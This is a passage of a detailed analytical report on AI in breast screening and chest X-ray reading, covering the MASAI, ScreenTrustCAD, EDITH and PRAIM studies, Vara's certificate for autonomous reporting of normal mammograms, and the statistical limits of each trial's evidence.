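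The cases in which doctors had answered "no pneumothorax" are a cleaner test. There were 339 of them, and doctors ordered a CT in 211 after the AI's alert. These account for at most 18 of the 30 percentage points, but the improvement is still large because the doctors would otherwise have missed the pneumothorax in these patients.

Every AI result in the experiment was correct, so the experiment could not measure how often the doctors would have followed a false alarm or accepted a false all-clear. The doctors left 128 of the 339 missed cases without a CT, although the AI had marked the pneumothorax on the image in front of them.

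## Two Swedish screening trials with fewer human readings

In nearly all of these experiments, doctors read old scans for which the researchers already had an answer, and no patient's care depended on the result. Two Swedish trials used AI in working breast screening programmes. In MASAI, in and around Malmö, AI sorted mammograms so that most went to one radiologist instead of two. In ScreenTrustCAD, in Stockholm, AI and two radiologists each read every mammogram, and the researchers worked out how well screening would have gone with AI in place of one radiologist.

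### One radiologist for most women

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. After a radiographer had taken a woman's images, a computer randomly assigned her to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading without AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

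In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score while they read. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to display the marks only after reading the images themselves. They were also told to recall women whose mammograms were in the riskiest 1% or so, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Difficult cases in either group could go to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

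MASAI therefore used AI for triage and decision support. The AI was not an independent second reader, because the radiologist already knew its score.

Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score first, which seems to invite automation bias. They hoped for a "beneficial bias", in which radiologists would raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring scans, knowing that cancer is rare among them, and overlook fewer cancers on high-scoring scans, where it is more common. This is a sensible way to use the score if it is right, but cancers that the AI scores low may be missed. The Nottingham readers found far fewer of the cancers that their software had missed when they read with it than when they read without it, and in MASAI no second radiologist would have looked at such a scan.

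In the AI group, 7.2% of the mammograms scored 10, so more than nine women in ten had a single human reading. Radiologists did 61,248 readings for the AI group and 109,692 for the control group, a reduction of 44.2%. Reading time probably fell by less, because the scans read only once were likely among the quickest to read.

Jessie Gommers, first author of the paper on the final results, says in ScienceBlog's *AI Catches More Breast Cancers and Cuts Radiologist Workload by Nearly Half* that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". A radiologist read every mammogram, but the screening programme used about 48,000 fewer human readings, and most women did not get the second radiologist's opinion they would normally have had.

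### More cancers, few extra false alarms

The table combines the screening results from Hernström and colleagues with the follow-up results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The numbers of interval cancers come from Lund University.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
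| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 51%. The radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group and recalled only 83 more women.

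The radiologists' judgement kept false alarms down. They recalled only 38.9% of the women whose mammograms the AI put in its extra-high-risk category, although they had been instructed to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Recalling every woman in that category would have produced many more false alarms.

The evidence that detection improved is stronger than the evidence for how much it improved. Sánchez describes an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group, a rise of about 20%. For the whole trial to reach 29%, the rates among the remaining 26,000 or so women must have been roughly 7.2 and 4.6. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to work with the AI and trusted it more. That could explain why the AI group's rate went up, but not why the control group's went down,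 so chance probably contributed.

MASAI also can't show which part of the procedure produced the gain, because several things changed at once. The radiologists had the scores, the marks and an instruction about the riskiest scans, and fewer scans were read a second time. A hospital that adopted only the triage or only the marks couldn't count on the same result.

### Why "12% fewer" is not a proven reduction

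Finding more cancers at screening helps women only if some of those cancers would otherwise have done harm. MASAI's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which appear between a clear screening result and the next round. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, 12% fewer than the control group's 1.76.

AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* presents the 12% reduction as an established effect. The difference is 11 cancers, with 82 in the AI group and 93 in the comparison group. If the two ways of reading were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time.

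The ratio of the two interval cancer rates is 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The ASCO Post reports an absolute difference of 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

Gommers and colleagues designed MASAI as a non-inferiority trial, which tested whether AI-supported reading was not much worse than double reading. In such a trial, researchers choose a margin in advance, here 20%, and claim success if the upper end of the confidence interval stays below it. The upper end was 1.18, just under the limit of 1.20, so MASAI passed. The upper end would have had to fall below 1.00 to show that AI reduced interval cancers.

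A 20% margin is fairly generous, since it would allow about 19 extra interval cancers in a group the size of MASAI's. Many women might accept that risk in return for 76 more cancers found at screening, but a programme that only wanted to save radiologists' time should acknowledge that the trial allowed for this risk.

ScienceBlog goes further than AusDoc and says that there were 12% fewer "aggressive" cancers, when the 12% covers interval cancers of every kind. Gommers and colleagues do report fewer of the more worrying ones:

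| Interval cancers | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive | 75 | 89 |
| Larger than 20 mm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Non-luminal A, the more aggressive subtypes | 43 | 59 |

All three differences favour AI, which is encouraging, but the categories overlap and Gommers and colleagues report the differences only descriptively. Even for the aggressive subtypes, where the difference is largest, a rough calculation gives a ratio of 0.73 with an interval from 0.49 to 1.08, so there may be no effect.

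The rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, is statistically significant, and at first sight it seems to settle the matter. But sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

AI group: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

Control group: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if just as many turn up afterwards. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. So about two-thirds of the improvement comes from the extra detections, all of which count as successes, including any cancers that would never have caused harm.

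### Overdiagnosis

Some breast cancers grow so slowly that the woman would have died of something else without ever knowing she had cancer. Doctors call finding such a cancer overdiagnosis. It is one of the main harms of screening, because nobody can tell at the time which cancers these are, and the woman may have surgery and radiotherapy for no benefit.

By the end of follow-up, 420 women in MASAI's AI group had been diagnosed with breast cancer, compared with 355 in the control group. Randomisation should have given the groups nearly equal numbers of women with cancer, and 65 is a large difference to be due to chance alone. The AI group's extra cases are therefore probably a mixture of cancers that would have been diagnosed later and cancers that would never have been diagnosed. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The other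 65 were not necessarily harmless, since many would have been found at the next screening round.

The types of cancer found give some reassurance about overdiagnosis. Of the 76, 53 were invasive. The rest were in situ, the non-invasive type most often suspected of being overdiagnosed. But both groups had three cases of low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, while the AI group had 12 more high-grade cases, which are more likely to become invasive. The AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive subtype, compared with six in the control group.

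Other figures are less reassuring. Among invasive cancers, the increase in detection was greatest for grade I, the least aggressive (100 in the AI group and 67 in the control group). Screening found more in situ cancers in the AI group, but that group did not have fewer in situ interval cancers (seven, compared with four in the control group). ScienceBlog reports the same pattern for luminal A cancers, which generally have a better prognosis. Radiologists in the AI group found 21% more of them, but the number that appeared between screening rounds did not fall.

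An expert panel takes a more favourable view in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, arguing that the additional cancers suggest a real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Screening is meant to find such cancers, but an overdiagnosed invasive cancer would usually look the same, which weakens the argument.

Overdiagnosis may also be rare. In AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening*, Blyuss and colleagues put it at 3.7% of all the cancers that screening detects, though estimates vary widely with the method. The proportion could be higher among the extra cancers found only with AI, because a test that detects fainter abnormalities will probably pick up more of the slow-growing ones.

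Later screening rounds could resolve much of this uncertainty. If AI only made diagnoses earlier, radiologists should find more cancers in the control group in the next round, and the gap of 65 should shrink. If the gap persists after both groups have had the same kind of reading for several rounds, overdiagnosis becomes the more likely explanation.

### One country and one AI system

MASAI took place at four sites with one make of mammography machine, and a single centre read all the images. Eleven of its 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year, and all but two had over five years' experience. Hernström and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not apply elsewhere. The dependence on experienced readers is probably the most serious limitation, because most women's images had only one reader, and the reader experiments suggest that incorrect AI results mislead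 less experienced radiologists more easily.

A co-author of Fenton's 2007 study of computer-aided detection (CAD) raised a related objection in a comment on the cardiologist Eric Topol's newsletter. American radiologists usually read alone, recall far more women and often use tomosynthesis, a form of three-dimensional mammography. The co-author also noted that CAD did well in early studies and then failed in ordinary American clinics.

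The comparison with CAD is a fair warning, because in the English CADET II trial one reader with CAD matched two readers without it. MASAI has no group in which one radiologist read without AI, so it doesn't directly show whether AI helps a radiologist who reads alone, as in Dallas. But AI-supported reading in MASAI found 29% more cancers than double reading, even though only one radiologist read most of the women's mammograms. CADET II found no such gain. It would be surprising if none of MASAI's advantage carried over to a radiologist working alone.

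Studies in other countries had similar results. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, cancer detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI while recalls fell by about a fifth, and the German PRAIM study also found more cancers while the recall rate stayed stable. Hernström and colleagues describe a Spanish study in which detection on mammograms rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000, although two radiologists still read each mammogram and recalls rose slightly. None of these studies assigned women at random, so differences between the groups or periods compared could explain some of the gains.

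The objection about relying on one AI system also applies to relying on one version of it. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and the maker has since released newer ones. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7 with version 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed or couldn't yet see, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%, so the newer version was no better. An update can evidently change which women get a second human reading, and no one will run a trial of 100,000 women for each version.

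MASAI has no mortality result and may never have a useful one. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* estimates that about 2.1 million screenings a year in its programme prevent around 1,300 deaths. At that rate, one round of screening for 53,000 women would prevent about 33. If AI made screening a tenth more effective, the AI group would have three fewer deaths, far too few to distinguish from chance. Researchers therefore have to rely on interval cancers and on how advanced cancers are when found. These are reasonable substitutes, but an improvement in either might still save few lives.

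### Stockholm's independent AI reader

ScreenTrustCAD comes closer to testing AI as a replacement second reader. Karin Dembrower and colleagues had two radiologists and an AI system read the mammograms of about 55,000 women. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes, the radiologists couldn't see the AI's results while reading, and a mammogram with a high enough AI score went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Two radiologists with access to the AI's findings then decided together whether to recall the woman.

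Because all three readers judged the same mammograms, the researchers could compare different combinations of readers. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, a difference of 11 cancers according to Hernström and colleagues. AuntMinnie reports that replacing one radiologist with AI would also have reduced false positives, and that AI alone performed about as well as the two radiologists.

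Fredrik Strand, the senior author, told AuntMinnie that ScreenTrustCAD and MASAI together made it safe to say that AI could assist radiologists and replace some of their readings. But ScreenTrustCAD, the Stockholm trial, didn't remove any human readings. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each knew that a colleague was reading it too. A radiologist who is the only human reader might be more careful, or more tired from a longer list. MASAI did remove human readings, but its remaining radiologist wasn't independent of the AI. Neither trial therefore tested, in practice, an AI that replaced the second reader and read independently of the first.

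Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI's much larger gain may come from its different software and from letting radiologists use the AI's information as they read. In Stockholm, a cancer that only the AI flagged could still be dismissed in the consensus discussion.

### What arbitration did with the AI's findings

Nearly 5,500 of the mammograms went to discussion, and 1,348 women were then asked back. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* groups the decisions by who flagged the mammogram. The last column is the product of the other two.

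| Flagged by | Recalled after discussion | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| Both radiologists and AI | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The radiologists dismissed more than 95% of the mammograms that only the AI had flagged. Of the women they did recall from this group, more than one in five had cancer, compared with about one in 30 of the women recalled after only a single radiologist had flagged their mammograms.

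Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* treats this as a sign that radiologists trust AI less than they should. That would fit the chest X-ray experiment, in which radiologists gave the AI's opinion about a quarter of the weight it deserved. But some of the caution was justified, because when only the AI flagged a mammogram, two radiologists had already cleared it, whereas when only one radiologist flagged it, one other radiologist and the AI had cleared it.

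The 22% also describes only the women whom the radiologists chose to recall, presumably those with the clearest signs, so it doesn't show how many cancers were among the mammograms they dismissed. They dismissed 954 of every 1,000 that only the AI flagged. If about 32 of those 954 women had cancer, recalling them all would have found cancer at the same rate as the recalls that a single radiologist prompted. The right test is to count the interval cancers among the dismissed cases, which Dembrower and colleagues planned to do once enough time had passed.

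Even so, a gap between 22% and 3.4% is hard to defend. For every 1,000 mammograms that only one radiologist had flagged, the discussions led to 142 recalls, which found about five cancers, compared with 46 recalls and about ten cancers for every 1,000 that only the AI had flagged. Recalling somewhat fewer of the women flagged only by one radiologist and somewhat more of those flagged only by the AI would probably have found more cancers for the same number of recalls.

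Some of the AI's advantage came from in situ cancers, which are the most prone to overdiagnosis, but its recalls were also much more likely to find invasive cancer. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that 13% of recalled women had invasive cancer when only the AI had flagged the mammogram, compared with 3.07% when only one radiologist had. If both analyses cover the same recalls, about 40% of the cancers flagged by the AI alone were in situ, compared with about 10% of those flagged by one radiologist alone.

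Arbitration would be harder in a programme that had actually removed one radiologist. In Stockholm, a mammogram flagged by AI and one radiologist was almost ten times as likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis as one flagged by AI alone. With one radiologist removed, roughly half of the mammograms flagged by AI and one radiologist would reach arbitration flagged by AI alone, because the radiologist who would have flagged them would be gone. If the arbitrators kept dismissing 95% of the scans that only the AI had flagged, they could miss many of the cancers that made AI look like a good replacement.

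### The UK trial

A trial in the United Kingdom is now directly testing AI as a replacement for a human reader. In November 2026, NHS England announced that the first women had received invitations to join the trial, called EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health). Nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites are due to take part over three years, starting in Cambridge. The government is paying £10 million for the trial through the National Institute for Health and Care Research.

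The trial started much later than planned. The Department of Health and Social Care (2025) announced it in February 2025, and BBC News' *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that five AI systems would go into use from that April. NHS England now refers to four systems that the researchers have tested for accuracy.

The trial registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), sets out three groups of equal size:

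- In the control group, two human experts read each mammogram.
- In the second group, one expert reads it and AI replaces the other.
- In the third group, AI reads first. One expert reads the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, knowing the AI's result, and those with a very high score always go to arbitration.

If the readers disagree, human arbitrators decide. The third group closely resembles MASAI, so the trial will compare triage with replacement in the same programme for the first time on this scale. The researchers randomise whole clinic days, not individual women, and randomly assign one AI system to each centre. That should show whether the results depend on the product, which neither Swedish trial could show.

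For each AI group, the researchers will look for at least one additional cancer per 1,000 women, a target based on MASAI, and no more than two additional recalls per 1,000. The first target may be too demanding for the replacement group. In Stockholm, one radiologist plus AI found only about 0.2 more cancers per 1,000 women than two radiologists did. If AI did equally well in the UK, it would miss the target by a long way. But it would still match two experts with about half the human readings, which might be good enough for a service short of radiologists.

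Women can opt out, and the researchers will record how many do and why, which will provide evidence of their willingness to take part. In MASAI, only 172 of 106,106 women opted out, far fewer than the opinion surveys might suggest. But they had to object when they came for screening, after receiving a letter or text message that linked to the details, and some may not have noticed that they could.

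British women will also need to understand what they are agreeing to. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) describes the replacement arrangement as AI looking, after the NHS expert, "for cancers that they might have missed". That phrase alone could equally describe an extra check or the loss of a human reader. In LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*, Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, similarly calls AI "a second pair of eyes". NHS England says more directly that the trial will test whether most images need only one specialist instead of two. A low opt-out rate will be better evidence of support for replacement if the women have understood this.

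According to the registry entry, recruitment will run until November 2028, and the main analysis will come before the researchers count interval cancers. That count requires a second screening round or more than three years of follow-up, so it will be ready in late 2031 at the earliest. Harden says more than a fifth of the UK's breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030, so the NHS may have to decide how many people should read each mammogram before it knows how many cancers the new arrangements miss.

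## The German system certified to clear normal mammograms alone

The Berlin company Vara now has a European certificate for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist reading them, whereas in the Swedish and British trials at least one person looks at every mammogram. The main evidence for the software comes from PRAIM, a study within the German screening programme in which two radiologists still read every scan.

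### A label and a warning

In PRAIM, 12 German sites screened 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either found it suspicious, it went to a consensus conference (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

The software labelled the least suspicious mammograms "normal" in the worklist before radiologists read them. It showed nothing at first for the most suspicious 1.5%, but if a radiologist cleared one of these scans, it displayed a warning and marked the suspicious area. The radiologist then had to accept or reject the warning. The other scans, about two-fifths of the total, got neither a label nor a warning.

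The warning appears after the radiologist has formed an opinion, which should limit automation bias. Radiologists see the "normal" label before they form an opinion, and Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that automation bias from this label may make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women. The label could also make them less likely to notice a cancer.

| | AI-supported reading | Reading without AI |
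|---|---|---|
| Women | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Recalls per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalls per 1,000, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Scans the AI labelled normal | 59.4% | 53.3% |
| Cancers radiologists found in those scans | 20 | 25 |

After adjustment, radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with AI (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and in situ cancers made up about 0.6 per 1,000 of that increase, so overdiagnosis is a concern here too. The rise in invasive cancers detected, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, and the small fall in recalls could both be due to chance.

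The warnings seem to have been valuable. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. More than a third of these recalls found cancer, compared with about one in seven recalls in the AI group as a whole. Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would otherwise have missed all 204 cancers. This claim may be too strong, because the other radiologist could have flagged some of them. It is also unclear how many cancers were among the 1,156 scans where radiologists rejected the warning.

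### Radiologists chose when to use the AI

PRAIM did not assign women to the two groups at random. For each scan, each radiologist could use Vara's viewer or the ordinary one, and the scan counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two radiologists used Vara's. Some radiologists used Vara's viewer for the scans the AI had labelled normal, then switched to the ordinary one for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer initially couldn't enlarge all four images of a mammogram together.

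This habit gave the AI group more than its share of easy scans, so a simple comparison would have made the AI look worse at finding cancer than it was. The researchers learned of this during the study and switched their analysis to a method called overlap weighting. They estimated the probability, *e*, that a scan would be in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether the AI had labelled it normal. Each scan in the AI group then counted as 1 − *e* of a scan, and each scan in the control group as *e*.

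Suppose a pair of radiologists used Vara's viewer for 90 of 100 scans labelled normal. Each of those 90 scans gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other ten gets 0.9, so both groups have a total weight of nine. Pairs who nearly always used one viewer therefore count for little, and the comparison relies mostly on pairs who used both.

Without the adjustment, the AI group had 16% more recalls than the control group, so the finding that AI raised detection without raising recalls depends on the statistical model. Eisemann and colleagues got similar results with several other methods. A placebo analysis, in which there was no real effect to find, showed a difference of only 0.8%, but its confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, which leaves room for a sizeable bias. The model accounted for whether the AI had labelled a scan normal, but not for whether the scan had looked suspicious to the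 radiologist deciding which viewer to use.

Vara also had a direct stake in the result. Some of the researchers worked there, including its co-founder Stefan Bunk.

### From second reader to no reader

A CE mark indicates that a product complies with EU law and lets the maker sell it across the EU. Screening programmes don't have to use a product that has one.

In October 2025, Vara received a certificate for AI that reads mammograms independently, as a second radiologist would. The software can replace the second of two radiologists, or a clinic with only one radiologist per scan could use it as an added reader. Vara (2025) credited PRAIM with making the approval possible, but AI did not replace either of the two radiologists for any woman in PRAIM. Vara also called its product the only AI on the market authorised for this role. This could be true only of products on sale at the time, because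 Kheiron, a British company, had previously obtained a CE mark for software to act as a second reader.

In June 2026, Vara (2026) announced another certificate, for software that reads three-dimensional mammograms. The certificate for autonomous reporting, which Vara calls "autonomous triage", followed in early September. The AI may now report scans it classifies as clearly normal, but at least one radiologist must read each of the others. Constantin (2026) notes in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* that the September certificate covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms.

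Australians in Pearce and colleagues' choice experiment found a similar triage option much less appealing than having two radiologists read every scan.

The phrase "at least one" lets programmes choose how many radiologists read the remaining scans. If the AI cleared 57% of scans, as it could have in PRAIM, and two radiologists read the rest, the number of human readings would fall by 57%. If one radiologist read the rest, it would fall by 78%, and no scan would have two human readers.

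### What PRAIM shows about unread scans

Vara describes PRAIM as "an important evidence base" for the autonomous certificate. Constantin correctly objects that the study tested a different way of using the AI, but PRAIM still provides some relevant evidence because radiologists read all the scans that an autonomous system would have cleared.

If radiologists stopped reading the scans that the AI labels normal, the only additional cancers missed would be those the radiologists would have found. In PRAIM, the AI labelled 262,055 scans normal, and radiologists found cancer in 45 of them.

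The rate was about one in 7,700 in the AI group and one in 4,300 in the control group. The gap is just small enough to be due to chance. Or the label may have made radiologists less careful, though they recalled slightly more of the women labeled normal in the AI group than in the control group. The control group's rate is probably the safer guide, since its radiologists did not read with the AI viewer.

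These rates imply that, for every 100,000 women screened, leaving the "normal" scans unread would mean missing between 7 and 13 of the roughly 620 cancers that radiologists would have found. It would also spare about 650 women a recall that found no cancer. Many people would consider that a reasonable exchange, especially where there are too few radiologists to read every scan promptly.

Eisemann and colleagues did a similar calculation after the study, treating every scan the AI labelled normal as if no one had read it. The AI group's detection rate was still 16.7% higher than with ordinary double reading, and its recall rate was 15.0% lower.

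The 16.7% gain overstates the case for leaving scans unread, because most of it comes from the AI's warnings on other scans. A programme could keep the warnings and still have radiologists read every scan, which gave a 17.6% gain. Leaving more than half of the scans unread would therefore lose a small part of the AI's benefit but require far fewer readings. It would save a smaller share of radiologists' time than of readings, because they spent an average of 39 seconds on a scan labelled normal and 67 seconds on any other.

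The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans just as they did in PRAIM. But cancer would be more than twice as common in those scans, at about 14 per 1,000 instead of 6. In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) warn that radiologists who rarely see normal images may lose confidence in recognising them. A worklist of harder cases could also tire them. However, radiologists might be more alert if they knew that cancer was more common.

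The result also depends on where the developer sets the threshold for "normal". According to the review *Screening Mammography and Artificial Intelligence*, the AI in earlier triage studies identified from 17% to 91% of normal mammograms. Vara aimed for about 60% in PRAIM and updated its AI models three times during the study. The miss rates above may not apply to a later version or a different threshold.

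Eisemann and colleagues wrote that guidelines or another authority should define a setting in which AI-supported reading can replace double reading, and that researchers should then evaluate it. A trial that left the scans the AI judged normal unread by radiologists in one randomly chosen group would evaluate such a setting directly. Vara cited no such trial when it announced the certificate.

### Monitoring without a human reader

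Vara attributes the certificate less to the AI model than to a monitoring system called ATMON. Vara says ATMON sets each site's threshold and tracks changes in mammography machines, daily performance signals, cancer detection and recalls. If any of these moves outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists. Vara says the system draws on seven years of monitoring its AI in clinics, but its announcements don't include the limits or how often a site would have crossed them.

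Independent evidence supports the need for such a system. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography AI in the NHS, first on 115,973 past mammograms and then live at 12 sites, where its results did not affect patients' care. The live test revealed a shift in the data, and the researchers had to recalibrate the AI's threshold. A programme that kept the original threshold could have cleared the wrong number of scans from the first day.

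A shift like this should be easy to detect, because the share of scans that the AI calls normal would change quickly. Missed cancers are much harder to notice. The median PRAIM site screened about 40,000 women in 20 months, enough to find about 150 cancers a year. If the AI began clearing a tenth of the cancers that radiologists used to find, the site would need nearly three years of screening, in which it would expect to find about 400 cancers, before the drop stood out from ordinary variation. Combining data from many sites would reveal the drop sooner, but only if the sites shared the fault.

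Hospitals normally catch reading errors by comparing two readers' reports, which is impossible if nobody reads the scan. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the scans that AI has cleared. This would help, but cancers are so rare among these scans that a small sample would contain almost none. At a rate of one cancer per 4,300 cleared scans, radiologists would have to read 43,000 to find about ten. Vara doesn't mention such a sample in its description of ATMON.

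### Rules and first reactions

Autonomous reporting does not fit the current German programme. Eisemann and colleagues say a binding national guideline governs the programme, and two radiologists read each mammogram independently. Vara says its system is already used in a large part of the programme, but in the older roles. The company gave the share as "more than 50%" in its press release and "more than 60%" in its chief executive's post on the same day. Constantin also noticed the inconsistency.

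Vara offers autonomous triage across Europe, but whether a screening programme can use it depends on each country's guidelines. Jonas Muff, Vara's chief executive, wrote in a post that programmes would not adopt it "tomorrow" and were not meant to, and that some guidelines do not yet permit it. Neither his post nor the press release names a programme that has started using it.

The certificate shows that EU law allows some scans to go unread by a person. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI. Vara argues that ATMON provides this oversight because people supervise the system as a whole instead of each result. Whether that is enough will depend on how regulators interpret "oversight" when no person sees the scan.

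Data protection law may also require hospitals to give patients a way to ask for a human reader. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to opt out of solely automated decisions that significantly affect them, and Nash and colleagues think this covers a clinical diagnosis. They were writing about the UK, but the EU's regulation contains the same article.

The UK's rules are stricter. Its regulations on medical radiation require a human operator to sign off the report of an image, so Nash and colleagues conclude that autonomous reporting is currently illegal there. The rules cover X-rays in general, including mammograms.

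Reaction to the certificate has come mainly from the trade press. In *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review*, TechRepublic (2026) suggested that the certificate may matter more as a precedent than for the number of scans it affects, and that patients may more readily accept AI that helps a doctor than AI that decides. The surveys support the second point. In one by the Royal College of Radiologists, cited by Nash and colleagues, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

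### The earlier certificate for chest X-rays

Vara claims in a press release that its certificate is the first anywhere for breast AI that reports screening scans as normal without a radiologist. That seems to be true for breast products, but it was not the first such certificate in radiology. In March 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark in the same risk class, IIb, for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays without a radiologist when they show no abnormality. Oxipit caused some confusion by first publishing the wrong document as proof, but Hardian Health, the regulatory consultancy that published *Autonomous Radiology AI*, later saw the correct one and confirmed that the certificate was genuine.

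A Danish study, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* by Plesner, Müller and colleagues, tested ChestLink on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at four hospitals. It compared ChestLink with the hospitals' own reports, using the opinion of three chest radiologists as the standard. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%), while the reports identified 72.3%, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. Only one of ChestLink's ten misses was critical, a faint sign of pneumonia.

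ChestLink achieved this by clearing very few X-rays. HealthDay (2023) reports that ChestLink could have correctly cleared 28% of the normal X-rays, or 7.8% of the total. Oxipit had said that ChestLink could automate up to 40% of daily reporting, according to FDAnews' *Oxipit Obtains CE Mark for Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application* (2022). That might be possible in a clinic where nearly everyone is healthy, but not in hospitals like these.

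Other systems vary widely. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of AI that separates normal from abnormal chest X-rays and found a pooled sensitivity of 97.8%. Only two of the studies were prospective, and the reviewers rated five at high risk of bias. The table uses their counts for six of the studies. The last column shows how often a scan the AI cleared was abnormal.

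| Where | Abnormal scans missed | Share of abnormal scans missed | Abnormal scans among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, hospitals (ChestLink) | 10 of 1,100 | 0.9% | 1 in 13 |
| Singapore, hospital | 299 of 12,711 | 2.4% | 1 in 20 |
| Netherlands, hospitals | 18 of 225 | 8.0% | 1 in 49 |
| South Korea, health screening | 18 of 650 | 2.8% | 1 in 140 |
| United Arab Emirates, visa screening | 749 of 19,632 | 3.8% | 1 in 1,250 |
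| India, general population | 1,011 of 3,033 | 33.3% | 1 in 1,000 |

The Indian system missed a third of the abnormal X-rays. An X-ray it cleared was still far less likely to be abnormal than one ChestLink cleared in Denmark, because almost everyone in the Indian sample was healthy. The Indian system's negative predictive value of 99.9% therefore doesn't show that it reads X-rays accurately.

The reviewers' own study in Moscow has the best figures, with 290 misses among 260,348 abnormal X-rays and no false alarms. These figures are hard to take at face value because they imply that 45% of people having preventive X-rays had an abnormality, while the usual range given in the review is 1% to 20%. The study may have counted every X-ray that the AI passed to a radiologist as abnormal, which would inflate both the AI's sensitivity and its specificity.

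The number of misses also doesn't show how serious they are. In a later study by Plesner's group, AI could clear 47.1% of unremarkable chest X-rays while missing 1% of the remarkable ones, compared with about 13% missed in the hospitals' reports. But AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out 'unremarkable' chest x-rays?* reports that the AI's mistakes were, on average, potentially more harmful than those in the reports. Plesner thought this was because radiologists, unlike the AI, consider the patient's situation. Radiologists know much less about the patient when they read a screening mammogram, so the difference in harm may be smaller there.

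## The New York proposal to let AI read first, and clinicians' objections

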